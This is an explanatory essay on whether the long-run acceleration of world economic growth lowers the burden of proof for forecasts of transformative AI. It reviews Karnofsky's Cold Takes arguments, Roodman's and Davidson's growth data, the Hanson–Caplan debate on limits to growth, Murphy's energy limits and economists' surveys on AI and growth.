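# Does the strangeness of modern economic growth answer scepticism about transformative AI?

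## The growth record and the idea of a sceptical prior

The growth-anomaly argument is a reply to people who find forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence (AI) too wild to believe. Transformative AI means, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as farming or industry did, and some forecasters think it is likely this century. Sceptics respond that the economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone can remember, so anyone who predicts a break from that pattern needs unusually good evidence. Forecasters who use the growth-anomaly argument point out that growth of a few percent a year is itself strange compared with the last several thousand years, and conclude that one more large change should not count as an extraordinary claim.

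Holden Karnofsky wrote out both sides of this exchange in *Forecasting transformative AI*, an essay published in August 2021. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and he admits he began on the listener's side. Two colleagues there, David Roodman and Tom Davidson, produced most of the economic analysis that the forecaster's reply relies on.

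### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world economy produces in a year. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson gives an equivalent definition that is more convenient for studying history: the number of people in the world multiplied by their average income. GWP can therefore double because the population doubles or because average income doubles. It leaves out some things, such as unpaid work within families, as Karnofsky acknowledges in *What is Economic Growth?*, a beginner's guide on the blog Cold Takes.

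The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which for small rates is close to 70 divided by the percentage. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% a year, 2.6 years at 30%, and 2,300 years at 0.03%. Because growth compounds, small differences in the annual rate produce large differences over time. After a century, an economy growing at 0.3% a year is about a third larger, while one growing at 3% is about nineteen times its original size.

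### The record since 5000 BCE

Most of the long-run figures in this debate come from Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, which joins published estimates of population and income into one series ending in 2019. For 10,000 BCE, the series has 4 million people living at subsistence, which Roodman puts at $400 per person a year in 1990 prices, giving a world economy of $1.6 billion. For 2019, the figure is $73.6 trillion.

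Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, summarised the series with three dates. Growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400, and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Roodman's estimates imply the following averages for selected periods.

| Period | Growth of GWP per year | Doubling time |
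|---|---|---|
| 5000–4000 BCE | 0.035% | 2,000 years |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | 1,600 years |
| 1000–1100 | 0.31% | 220 years |
| 1400–1500 | 0.37% | 190 years |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 130 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.8% | 80 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 39 years |
| 1950–2019 | 3.9% | 18 years |

Davidson's dates are less precise than they sound. Growth had already reached 0.3% in the eleventh century, before output stalled in the thirteenth and shrank in the fourteenth. Growth since 1913 has averaged about 3%, but it was much slower through two world wars and a depression than it was after 1950. If the two later thresholds are dated to 1000 and 1950, the gaps between the steps become 6,000 years and 950 years. The second step still took far less time than the first, but the contrast is about half as large. The oldest figures are also uncertain, since estimates of Roman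 incomes draw on a single surviving wheat price for a century of Roman Egypt, as the magazine Asterisk reports.

For most of this history, growth meant more people. Between 5000 BCE and 1500 CE, on Roodman's estimates, the population rose from 5 million to 438 million, while average income rose only from $404 to $625 a year. Income per person took off only in the last two centuries, but its growth in the leading countries has been steady. Economists call the countries with the highest incomes and the most advanced technology the "frontier", and usually use the United States to represent them. Davidson puts frontier growth, the growth of output per person in those countries, at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of speeding up. That figure is rounded and slightly high. Roodman puts the American rate at 1.7% since 1820. Our World in Data's *Two ways of measuring 160 years of economic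 growth* reports that the average American was 13 times as rich in 2022 as in 1860, which works out at 1.6% a year.

World growth can run well above frontier growth when the population is rising or when poorer countries are catching up by adopting what richer ones already have. From 1950 to 2019 world population grew by 1.6% a year and average income by 2.2%. Catch-up growth ends as a country nears the frontier, as it did in Japan, and population growth has been slowing since the late 1960s, so a forecaster who looks only at the recent past will tend to expect world growth to fall gradually towards the frontier rate.

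### Two charts from one set of numbers

Plotted on an ordinary linear scale, world output stays almost flat for millennia and then shoots upward. That shape alone doesn't show that the growth rate rose, because anything that grows by a constant percentage looks like that over a long enough period.

A logarithmic chart spaces the side axis by multiples, so that the step from $1 billion to $10 billion is as tall as the step from $10 billion to $100 billion. Constant percentage growth now appears as a straight line, and a faster rate as a steeper one. If the line bends upward, the growth rate itself has risen. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, drew the same series both ways and laid the best-fitting straight line over the logarithmic version. The fit is poor. The data sag below the line for long stretches and then climb through it, which is the mark of superexponential growth,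 meaning growth whose percentage rate itself rises over time. (Economists disagree about whether the bend is one smooth curve or a few separate jumps.)

A chart's starting date matters as much as the scale of its axis. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky shows two logarithmic charts of the same data. One starts in 1950 and shows a nearly straight line, with a dotted extension at the same slope. The other starts in 5000 BCE and shows a jagged line that gets steeper over time, with several dotted lines extending from it towards quite different futures.

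Both charts are accurate. In every decade since 1950, world output in Roodman's series grew by between roughly 3% and 5% a year. Newer data look even steadier. Our World in Data's *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady* finds that average world income rose by about 2% a year from 1994 to 2024, interrupted only by the financial crisis of 2008–09 and the pandemic of 2020. Someone who knew only these decades could reasonably think that growth of a few percent a year was normal.

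Part of the steepness on the longer chart comes from its scale. The period since 1950 takes up one-hundredth of the width, so growth in that period would look nearly vertical at almost any rate. The increase in the growth rate does not depend on the scale, though. World output grew about 2,600-fold in the 6,950 years before 1950 and then 14-fold in the next 69, and the recent growth rate is more than a hundred times that of the fifth millennium BCE.

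Which chart to use depends partly on how far ahead one is forecasting. For the near future, Davidson would put more weight on the recent record, which has better data, and for longer horizons he would put increasing weight on the older record. A forecast for the whole of this century falls between these cases, which makes it harder to decide how to weight the two records.

### Transformative AI and explosive growth

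The term "transformative AI" goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016), which defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This defines AI by its effects, whereas two related terms define it by its abilities. Artificial general intelligence is a machine able to perform any intellectual task that a human can, and a superintelligence is one that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. A system that only sped up scientific research might be neither of these and still be transformative. By 2021 Karnofsky had shortened the definition to "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future."

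Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that would bring about a change on the scale of the one that followed the industrial revolution. Readers kept taking the term to mean something smaller, perhaps because business writers talk so freely of a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this, Luke Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change in these measures after the industrial revolution was much larger than any caused by the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

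Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy researcher, proposed a measurable threshold: AI is transformative if it drives GWP to grow by 20–30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Davidson calls GWP growth above 30% a year explosive growth. At that pace, the world economy would double at least every two to three years. To illustrate the speed, Davidson notes that Britain and the United States took from 1880 to 1950 to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the speed, that would have taken seven years, and going from the first commercial mobile phone in 1983 to 3.5 billion smartphone users in 2021 would have taken about four.

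Transformative AI and explosive growth overlap but differ. Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI also covers AI that transforms the world through surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it is easy to imagine that happening while output grows at an ordinary pace. Evidence about economic growth therefore bears directly on explosive growth but only indirectly on transformative AI in the broad sense.

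Expert forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, compares two of them. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years, a change that statisticians would struggle to detect. The research group Epoch AI has suggested that growth could exceed 20% a year once certain preconditions hold, and at that rate the world economy would double in under four years. The two forecasts have different horizons, so they do not strictly contradict each other.

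### What makes a claim extraordinary

Karnofsky compares the listener's reaction to the way people treat a founder who says their startup will be the next Google. People start out doubtful, without needing to find a flaw in the business plan, because nearly all startups end up nothing like Google, and most of their founders were hopeful too. The founder then has to show what makes this company different.

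Probability theory has names for the parts of that reasoning. The *prior* is the probability one gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. The *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate the prior, here all startups. *Odds* are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor.

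Suppose a commuter wonders whether the operator has cancelled the 8.15. Over the past year it cancelled that train on 5% of weekday mornings, so the prior odds of a cancellation are 1 to 19. The commuter then finds the platform empty. Most passengers check their phones before setting out, so the platform is empty on half of the mornings with a cancellation, but on only 5% of other mornings. The Bayes factor is therefore 50 divided by 5, or 10. Multiplying the prior odds by 10 gives odds of 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%.

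If it also snowed overnight, and the operator cancels the train on 20% of snowy mornings, then using snowy mornings as the reference class gives prior odds of cancellation of 1 to 4. If an empty platform is equally strong evidence of a cancellation whether or not it snowed, the odds rise to 10 to 4, a probability of about 71%. The commuter saw the same empty platform in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of reference class.

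In these terms, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" means that a claim with a very low prior needs evidence with a very large Bayes factor. A claim that starts at 1 in 10 reaches even odds with a Bayes factor of 9, while one that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a factor of 999. The *burden of proof* is the strength of evidence needed to get from the prior to a credible probability, so it also depends on what probability counts as credible. A 1 in 10 chance of something as large as a second industrial revolution would be worth taking seriously, and getting there from 1 in 1,000 takes a factor of 111.

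Karnofsky accepts the maxim but denies that it has much force here, because transformative AI within a few decades "is not as extraordinary a claim as one might think." That is a claim about the prior, which depends on the reference class. The last 150 years at the frontier include no year with growth anywhere near 30%, so a forecaster who uses that period will start with a very low probability. The last seven thousand years include two tenfold rises in the growth rate of the world economy. By a crude count, that gives about a one in 35 chance of such a rise in any given century, which is lower than one might guess from the long chart. To start higher, the forecaster has to argue that the rises have been coming closer together, or that this century differs from the others in some way that matters.

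## The case that a strange era lowers the burden of proof

How much the long growth record should change anyone's prior depends partly on how long growth of a few percent a year can last. In a 2021 series of essays on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that such growth cannot last long by historical standards, and that this should change how people respond to forecasts about AI. The steps of his argument are spread across the essays and are set out in order below.

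1. World output has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, far faster than in any earlier era.
2. It cannot keep growing at that rate for even another 10,000 years.
3. The present is therefore a rare and temporary period, which will probably end in stagnation, in an explosion of growth or in collapse.
4. People who live in such a period should not be surprised by a radical change in their own century.

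Conclusion: transformative AI this century is not an extraordinary claim, and a careful forecast of it can be credible without extraordinary evidence.

The first premise comes from Roodman's series. The second comes from arithmetic and physics, and predates Karnofsky's essays. The fourth is the easiest to dispute, because a temporary period can still last thousands more years.

In his essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky presents four main lines of analysis and discloses that three rely on reports from Open Philanthropy, which he helped run at the time.

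### Hanson's limits to growth

In September 2009 the economist Robin Hanson wrote on the blog Overcoming Bias that growth could not continue at familiar rates for ten thousand more years. He expected people to eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and the speed of light to limit how fast they could reach new ones. The economist Bryan Caplan objected at Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter." He asked why output couldn't grow by 1% or even 10% a year forever inside simulations once people have convincing virtual reality.

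Hanson (2009) replied in *Limits To Growth* by projecting forward a world economy that doubles every 15 years, or grows about 4.7% a year. In ten thousand years it would double 667 times, growing by a factor of 10²⁰⁰. The galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light years, has about 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support 10¹³⁰ economies the size of today's. Counting ten billion people in today's economy, that means 10¹⁴⁰ people per atom at the present standard of living, or one person per atom living 10¹⁴⁰ times as well.

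Hanson thought the first option physically impossible. He showed how strange the second was by turning it into a gamble. Suppose the satisfaction of someone at subsistence rises with the square root of income, so that four times the income brings twice the satisfaction. They can either have today's average income, twenty times subsistence, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get the 10¹⁴⁰ standard of living only if every die comes up 1. They should choose the dice, because the certain income raises their satisfaction about 4.5-fold, while a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance of a 10⁷⁰-fold rise is worth a 10-fold rise on average. Hanson could not believe that any experience open to creatures like us would justify taking such odds.

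In a second Econlib post, Caplan imagined a universe containing one person and a perfect virtual reality machine that makes whatever the person thinks come true. He asked why we shouldn't call that standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked whether this person would stake half an ordinary income on an arbitrarily small chance of playing god. Someone who refused would be putting a finite value on the experience. Caplan judged a standard of living by how fully people get what they want, while Hanson judged it by what they would give up to have it. Hanson's test is closer to what economic output means, since economists value output at the prices people pay.

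Hanson drew a different lesson from the calculation than Karnofsky later did. Because populations can grow quickly and economies cannot keep doing so for ever, he expected average incomes to fall back towards subsistence in the distant future. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he described the present as a brief burst of growth and discovery between long, slow eras. He suggested that our distant descendants may remember it as the time when history depended on a few choices about things like nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and "rampaging robots".

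Caplan found this pessimism odd in someone who had also speculated that the economy might start doubling every few days within a few decades. But the two ideas are compatible, because an economy growing that fast would reach its limits sooner.

### Eighty more centuries

Karnofsky redid the calculation in *This Can't Go On* with assumptions more favourable to continued growth. He used 2% a year, his estimate of frontier growth, instead of the faster world rate. After 8,200 years the economy would be 1.02⁸²⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, times its present size.

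Karnofsky calculated the number of atoms in the Milky Way from a high estimate of its mass, treating all of it as hydrogen, the lightest element, which gives about 5.4 × 10⁶⁹. In 8,200 years, the economy would then have to fit about six of today's world economies into each of those atoms. This count overstates the atoms we could use, because astronomers think most of the galaxy's mass is dark matter, which isn't made of atoms, and nobody could travel more than 8,200 light years in that time, a small fraction of the way across the galaxy.

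The exact limit has little effect on how long growth can last. If the galaxy could support an economy a million times larger than Karnofsky's figure, growth at 2% a year would reach that higher limit about 700 years later. The growth rate matters much more. At each rate below, output would reach 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after the time shown.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to reach 3 × 10⁷⁰ times today's output |
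|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 16,300 years |
| 2% | 35 years | 8,200 years |
| 3% | 23 years | 5,500 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 620 years |
| 100% | 1 year | 235 years |

Karnofsky infers that this century is likely to be among the 80 or so with the fastest economic growth of all time. So far, only the twentieth century has had growth close to the present rate, and no more than about 82 future centuries could match it. He notes in a footnote that if civilisation repeatedly shrank and recovered, it could fit in more centuries of fast growth without the economy ever reaching its limit. Otherwise, growth at today's rate could continue for less time than has passed since people began farming.

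### Growth without more matter

Some of Karnofsky's readers thought it obvious that 2% growth could not last 8,200 years. Others repeated Caplan's objection that, with enough creativity, people could keep improving the quality of life without using ever more material. Karnofsky granted in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that this was possible in theory. If someone discovered an experience that the market valued at $10⁸⁵, one person having it would make the economy about 10⁷¹ times its present size, since world output is a little under $10¹⁴ a year. The only atoms involved might be the 10²⁸ or so in that person's body.

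To show what such a price would mean, he imagined someone who valued their own life at a year of world output and cared only about average outcomes. That person would accept almost certain death in exchange for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of the experience. If the galaxy contained one such person for every atom and they all took the gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that every one of them died. Karnofsky admitted that the illustration is imperfect, because someone might pay a huge sum for an experience but be unwilling to risk their life for it at those odds.

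In his second illustration, Karnofsky supposes, implausibly, that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as everything the world produces in a year. A year of such seconds would be worth about 30 million times today's annual output. (His figure for the number of seconds in a year is ten times too high, but correcting it moves his dates by little more than a century.) He then supposes that every atom in the galaxy is a person having such a year. An economy growing at 2% would reach that total in about 9,000 years. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people's years would have to be 20 billion times better.

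Karnofsky thinks that if anyone ever created that much value, steady growth would be an unlikely way to get there. People would first have to discover what makes experiences valuable and how to arrange matter to produce valuable ones. Once they knew that, they would probably rearrange everything quickly and reach the limits, rather than improve things by 2% a year for thousands of years.

Counting atoms may be the wrong way to set a limit, since a computer's output depends on how its atoms are arranged, but physics limits arrangements too. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a region of space of a given size and energy can hold. For the Milky Way it is roughly 10¹⁰⁷ bits, and 2% growth would multiply output by that number in about 12,400 years. This doesn't refute Caplan, because nothing in physics fixes how much value a bit can carry, but counting bits instead of atoms gives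 a much more generous limit that growth would still reach only about 4,000 years later.

A better reply to Karnofsky is that he assumes 2% growth in the statistics means 2% more of whatever is valuable about the world's output. But statisticians compare each year's output with the previous year's, using the prices of the time, and chain the yearly changes together. A chain of 8,200 increases of 2% could end in an economy that nobody would value at 10⁷⁰ times today's if they compared the two directly. His calculation is therefore stronger evidence against 8,200 years of 2% growth in value than against the same growth in official figures.

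The weaker result is probably enough for the growth-anomaly argument, because Karnofsky never claimed to have proved that long-run 2% growth is impossible. He asks what positive reason anyone has to expect it. The trend is only a couple of hundred years old and would have to continue for another ten thousand, so the fact that it has lasted this long is a poor reason to expect that it will.

### The energy version

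The physicist Tom Murphy found a much nearer limit by looking at energy instead of output. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), he noted that American energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. For convenience he assumed 2.3% for the world, which multiplies energy use by ten every century, and started from the 12 terawatts the world was then using. After 275 years, people would need all the power that 20%-efficient solar panels could produce if they covered all the Earth's land. After about 1,350 years they would need the sun's whole output, and after about 2,450 years the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way.

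Karnofsky cites this result as 2,500 years and notes that it assumes the average star is as bright as the sun. If that assumption is wrong by a factor of ten, the date shifts by only a century.

A new energy source such as nuclear fusion would not remove the limit on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. In *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 article in Nature Physics, Murphy calculated that at the same growth rate, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He uses this result to show that such growth is absurd, not to forecast it, and notes that growth in energy use seems to have been slowing for 50 years.

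Output has grown faster than energy use, though, which economists call decoupling. The energy used per dollar of world output has fallen by about 1% a year, so output has grown by about 3% a year while energy use has grown by 2%. Murphy doubts that decoupling can continue for long. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and the best lights are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum.

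Murphy also considers an economy that keeps growing tenfold each century after its use of physical resources has stopped growing. If physical goods start as half of the economy, they make up 5% of it after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would be almost free. He thinks this is absurd, because everyone needs food and energy, and one rich person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods will always keep a minimum share of spending, and that growth must stop once their share falls to that minimum.

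The last step does not follow. If physical goods stayed at a quarter of all spending and never increased in quantity, while everything else grew by 2% a year, measured output would still grow by about 1.5% a year, because statisticians weight each part of the economy by its share of spending. Murphy's calculation shows that energy use must level off within centuries, but it is much weaker evidence about when output must. Karnofsky mentions the calculation only in passing, and the case for his second premise rests mainly on the argument about atoms.

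### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky describes three main possibilities for what happens if growth cannot continue at this rate, though he allows for others.

In a stagnation, growth slows until the economy reaches its maximum size, and people then argue over how to divide it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* uses Hanson's calculation to argue for this outcome, with growth rates close to zero. The slowdown could take centuries or millennia.

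In an explosion, growth speeds up until the economy doubles every year, or even every week or hour. Karnofsky thinks this would require a technology that could do the work of human minds and be copied at will, such as advanced AI or digital people (computer simulations of human beings). The explosion would also be short. By his figures, an economy that doubled every year would hit the limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month would hit them within 20.

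In a collapse, a catastrophe kills everyone or sets civilisation back so far that it never again reaches today's growth rate. Karnofsky admits that nothing in the growth charts suggests this. He includes collapse because people know it is possible, and lists climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI as the risks that seem serious and hard to quantify.

Karnofsky does not think gradual stagnation is the most likely of the three, because the long chart shows growth accelerating and Roodman's extrapolation of it leads to infinite growth this century. Karnofsky takes this to mean growth as fast as physical limits allow. The atom calculation doesn't support his view, since growth that fades gradually over the next five thousand years would satisfy the limits just as well as an explosion in 2060. The argument for an explosion has to rely on the past acceleration and the belief that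 it will resume.

Karnofsky adds that discoveries, like economic growth, are concentrated in recent centuries. Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* starts four million years ago, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the period since 1500. Reference books may favour the recent past, as he concedes, and far more people have been alive in recent centuries to make discoveries. Still, only a very large bias could explain that ratio, so economic statistics are not the only evidence that the period is strange.

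He compares the world to a plane accelerating down a runway while the passengers discuss how to make their seatbelts comfortable. He says some people should keep planning for steady growth, but nearly all news and analysis already assumes it.

### Every view is "wild"

A sceptic might accept that growth must change and still find Karnofsky's picture of the future too strange to believe. Karnofsky (2021), in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, an essay about space rather than economics, answers that no alternative looks ordinary. He thinks AI could cause an explosion in productivity by 2100, after which our descendants, human or digital, could begin to settle the galaxy. That would put people alive today at the start of a change affecting billions of stars for billions of years. He says its apparent absurdity was probably the main reason he doubted such arguments for many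 years.

Karnofsky considers two ways to avoid the conclusion that we live at an astonishing moment. The "conservative" view is that our descendants will settle the galaxy, but that it will take 500 years, or even 100,000. This view leads to the same conclusion, because the difference between 100 years and 100,000 is less than a pixel wide on a timeline of the galaxy's history. The "skeptical" view is that it will never happen. Space settlement may be impossible, people may not want it, humanity may die out first, or another species may get in the way. Karnofsky thinks there is a more than 50% chance that something like this will prevent settlement, but that it would take wild confidence about technology, human choices or aliens to call it overwhelmingly likely.

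This argument draws on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. Our position would be ordinary if other beings had already filled the galaxy, or if computers and space travel seemed impossible, but we observe neither. Karnofsky favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which would make our position unusual whatever happens next. He says that signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him a long way from this view, because whatever had stopped other species from spreading would probably stop us too.

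The essay effectively weakens the feeling that a sensible person must expect an unremarkable future, but it gives less reason to expect transformative AI soon. Karnofsky concedes that the conservative view lacks the same urgency for people alive now, and a sceptic who expects transformative AI in the year 3000 can agree with nearly everything in the essay.

### From "too wild" to separate priors

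In his essay on the burden of proof, Karnofsky guesses that people who call a forecast too wild have some reference class in mind, as they do when they doubt that a startup will be the next Google. He considers in turn several reference classes that could apply to AI, each with its own prior.

One way to set the burden of proof starts from the number of centuries in human history, very few of which can be the most important. Another starts from the decades that researchers have already spent trying to build highly capable AI. Using little more than the length and scale of that effort, an Open Philanthropy report estimated the chance of artificial general intelligence at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. A third starts from steady economic growth, and the growth-anomaly argument directly addresses only this one.

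A fourth prior comes from failed predictions about AI, since people often say that enthusiasts have always thought human-level AI was close. Karnofsky cites an Open Philanthropy review which found that this hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people now commonly exaggerate even that peak. The boom of the early 1980s seems to have been mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks. If so, the record contains only one clear period of excessive optimism about human-level AI, which is a weak reason to dismiss a careful forecast today.

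Karnofsky responds more briefly to some other objections. Many people have claimed that their own cause matters more than any other, and most of them must have been wrong. No established field of experts supports his forecast, though he says none contradicts it either, because no field studies the question. It bothers him that such objections are so general. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, and this kind of reasoning would reliably lead them to deny it.

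That complaint is weaker than it looks. Expecting every lottery player to lose is a good rule, even though it is wrong about every winner. Karnofsky's best answer, in a footnote, is that we should not assume overwhelming evidence will always be available when we need it. A lottery winner can check the ticket, but people living shortly before a technological upheaval might not have such clear evidence until it was too late to prepare.

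In 2021, Karnofsky set out to defend forecasts of AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He put the chance of something close enough to this to count as transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He thought there was at least an even chance that humans as we know them would stop being the main force in world events soon afterwards.

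Karnofsky does not claim that the growth record implies these numbers. The steadiness of recent growth makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. For later dates he points to Roodman's extrapolation, which implies explosive growth between 2043 and 2065, but he presents it "more as a perspective on the 'burden of proof'" than as his main forecast. Roodman warned that his model fits the industrial revolution badly, and said it should only make an upswing in the next century seem more plausible. Karnofsky turned to other methods to estimate the timing of transformative AI, and left them for later essays in the series.

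## Scepticism because growth has been steady for 150 years

A sceptic can accept that growth of a few percent a year must end within ten thousand years and still expect it to last until 2100. The economy of the next 75 years will presumably look more like today's than like that of the Bronze Age. The sceptic therefore bases their prior on the last 150 years, when frontier growth was about 2% a year.

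### The case for the last 150 years

Frontier growth held steady through inventions that one might have expected to change it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that Thomas Edison had barely begun experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet all followed. None seems to have changed America's long-run growth rate, although many spread through the whole economy and some automated parts of research itself.

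Computers are the hardest case to explain for anyone predicting that growth will speed up. A desktop machine now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Someone who foresaw this in 1970 could have made a good argument that growth was about to take off, and would have been wrong. Perhaps growth would have fallen below 2% without computers and earlier inventions, in which case AI may simply be the next invention that keeps it there.

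The sceptic also has reasons to discount the older growth record. The data are poor, and they cover societies without research laboratories, stock markets or mass schooling. Growth may also have worked differently then. In Davidson's account, it sped up before about 1880 because more output supported more people, who had more ideas. More output stopped leading to more people when people in rich countries began having fewer children. If the cause of the earlier acceleration is gone, that acceleration is weak evidence about growth this century.

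Compared with the last 150 years, growth of 30% a year looks bizarre. Even China's catch-up growth averaged only 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, a review of Davidson's report, Benjamin Jones noted that 30% growth would raise income per person about 700-fold in 25 years (he rounds this up to 1,000), whereas American income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving. Davidson answered that much of humanity's earlier progress went into feeding more people, and that ten years of 30% growth would be more like repeating the past century. Jones granted the point and found a decade at that rate more plausible than a century, which would multiply incomes by 250 billion.

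The two also disagreed about what the earlier acceleration shows. Davidson had argued that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, and so might do so again. Jones objected that the ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If growth was 0.03% for long periods, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was sometimes zero, the ratio is infinite. He thinks history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to conclude that growth would never rise by more than 0.3 percentage points.

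Davidson's reply works well against someone who calls 30% growth impossible, but less well against someone who calls it unlikely, because an economist in 1600 who expected growth to stay slow would have been right for more than two hundred years.

Still, 150 years is not a very long record for a forecast that covers another 74. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that a pattern will continue using only how long it has lasted so far. It gives steady growth a 151 in 225 chance, or 67%, of lasting until 2100. That leaves a one in three chance of a break, but growth could slow down, or speed up by much less than the tenfold rise that forecasters of explosive growth have in mind.

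Economists know more than the formula assumes, but their theories don't clearly favour constant growth. Davidson found that in most models, growth stays constant only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and a slightly different value sends growth towards zero or infinity. This made him more inclined to see the recent period of steady growth as temporary, and he thinks a slowdown will most likely follow unless AI prevents it. He also notes that the trend is less striking in England and western Europe than in the United States, so the sceptic's best evidence comes largely from one country.

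### What economists forecast

Economists mostly side with the sceptic. In the most recent and comprehensive expert survey on growth to 2100 that Davidson could find in 2021, every expert put a 90% chance on growth in income per person averaging less than 5% a year. The mean forecast was 2.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Normal distributions fitted the answers well and would put the chance of explosive growth far below 1%.

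Davidson gives three caveats. The respondents did not specialise in forecasting growth over such long periods, and rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. The survey showed them growth rates for 1900–2000 and a warm-up question about recent American growth, but nothing about the longer record or how AI might speed growth up. It also included no questions about explosive growth, and did not let respondents comment on outcomes they thought less than 10% likely.

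An average over a long period can also hide explosive growth near the end. An economy that grew by 2% a year for eighty years and then by 30% a year for ten would have a compound average of 4.8% a year, just inside the experts' 90% confidence range.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey that asked about AI directly. The respondents, surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026, were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Nearly all the economists worked on AI or on growth and technology. Open Philanthropy funded the survey, which took respondents about eight hours on average.

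Respondents first forecast growth in American gross domestic product (GDP), the national equivalent of GWP, taking everything they knew into account. They then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and matches the cost and reliability of people today. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance. The table shows the median forecasts for annual growth in 2045–49, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles for the rapid scenario.

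| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the AI experts' 90th percentile is less than a third of the threshold for explosive growth. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Faster progress than the economists expected would therefore not persuade most of them, since they forecast only 3.5% growth when told to assume it.

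The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' written reasons. These include ageing populations, trade wars, the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the decades businesses took to benefit from electricity and personal computers. Several economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

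That last reason is the same argument from 150 years of steady growth, so the survey is not fully independent evidence for it. The sample was also younger and more European than the economists invited, though reweighting the answers made little difference. The published distributions group all growth rates above 10% together, so they don't show how many economists see a real chance of 30% growth.

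In 2025 the Clark Center asked its panel of leading American economists a less detailed question. Karger and colleagues report that most agreed AI would raise productivity over the next decade but were unsure by how much.

### How slow tasks hold back the rest

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to bottlenecks, which economists also call weak links. Suppose each patient at a clinic needs an hour of paperwork and an hour of nursing, and the clinic has ten clerks and ten nurses. Software then takes over all the paperwork. The clinic can't treat any more patients until the clerks retrain as nurses. Once they all have, it can treat twice as many, but better paperwork software can't raise that number any further.

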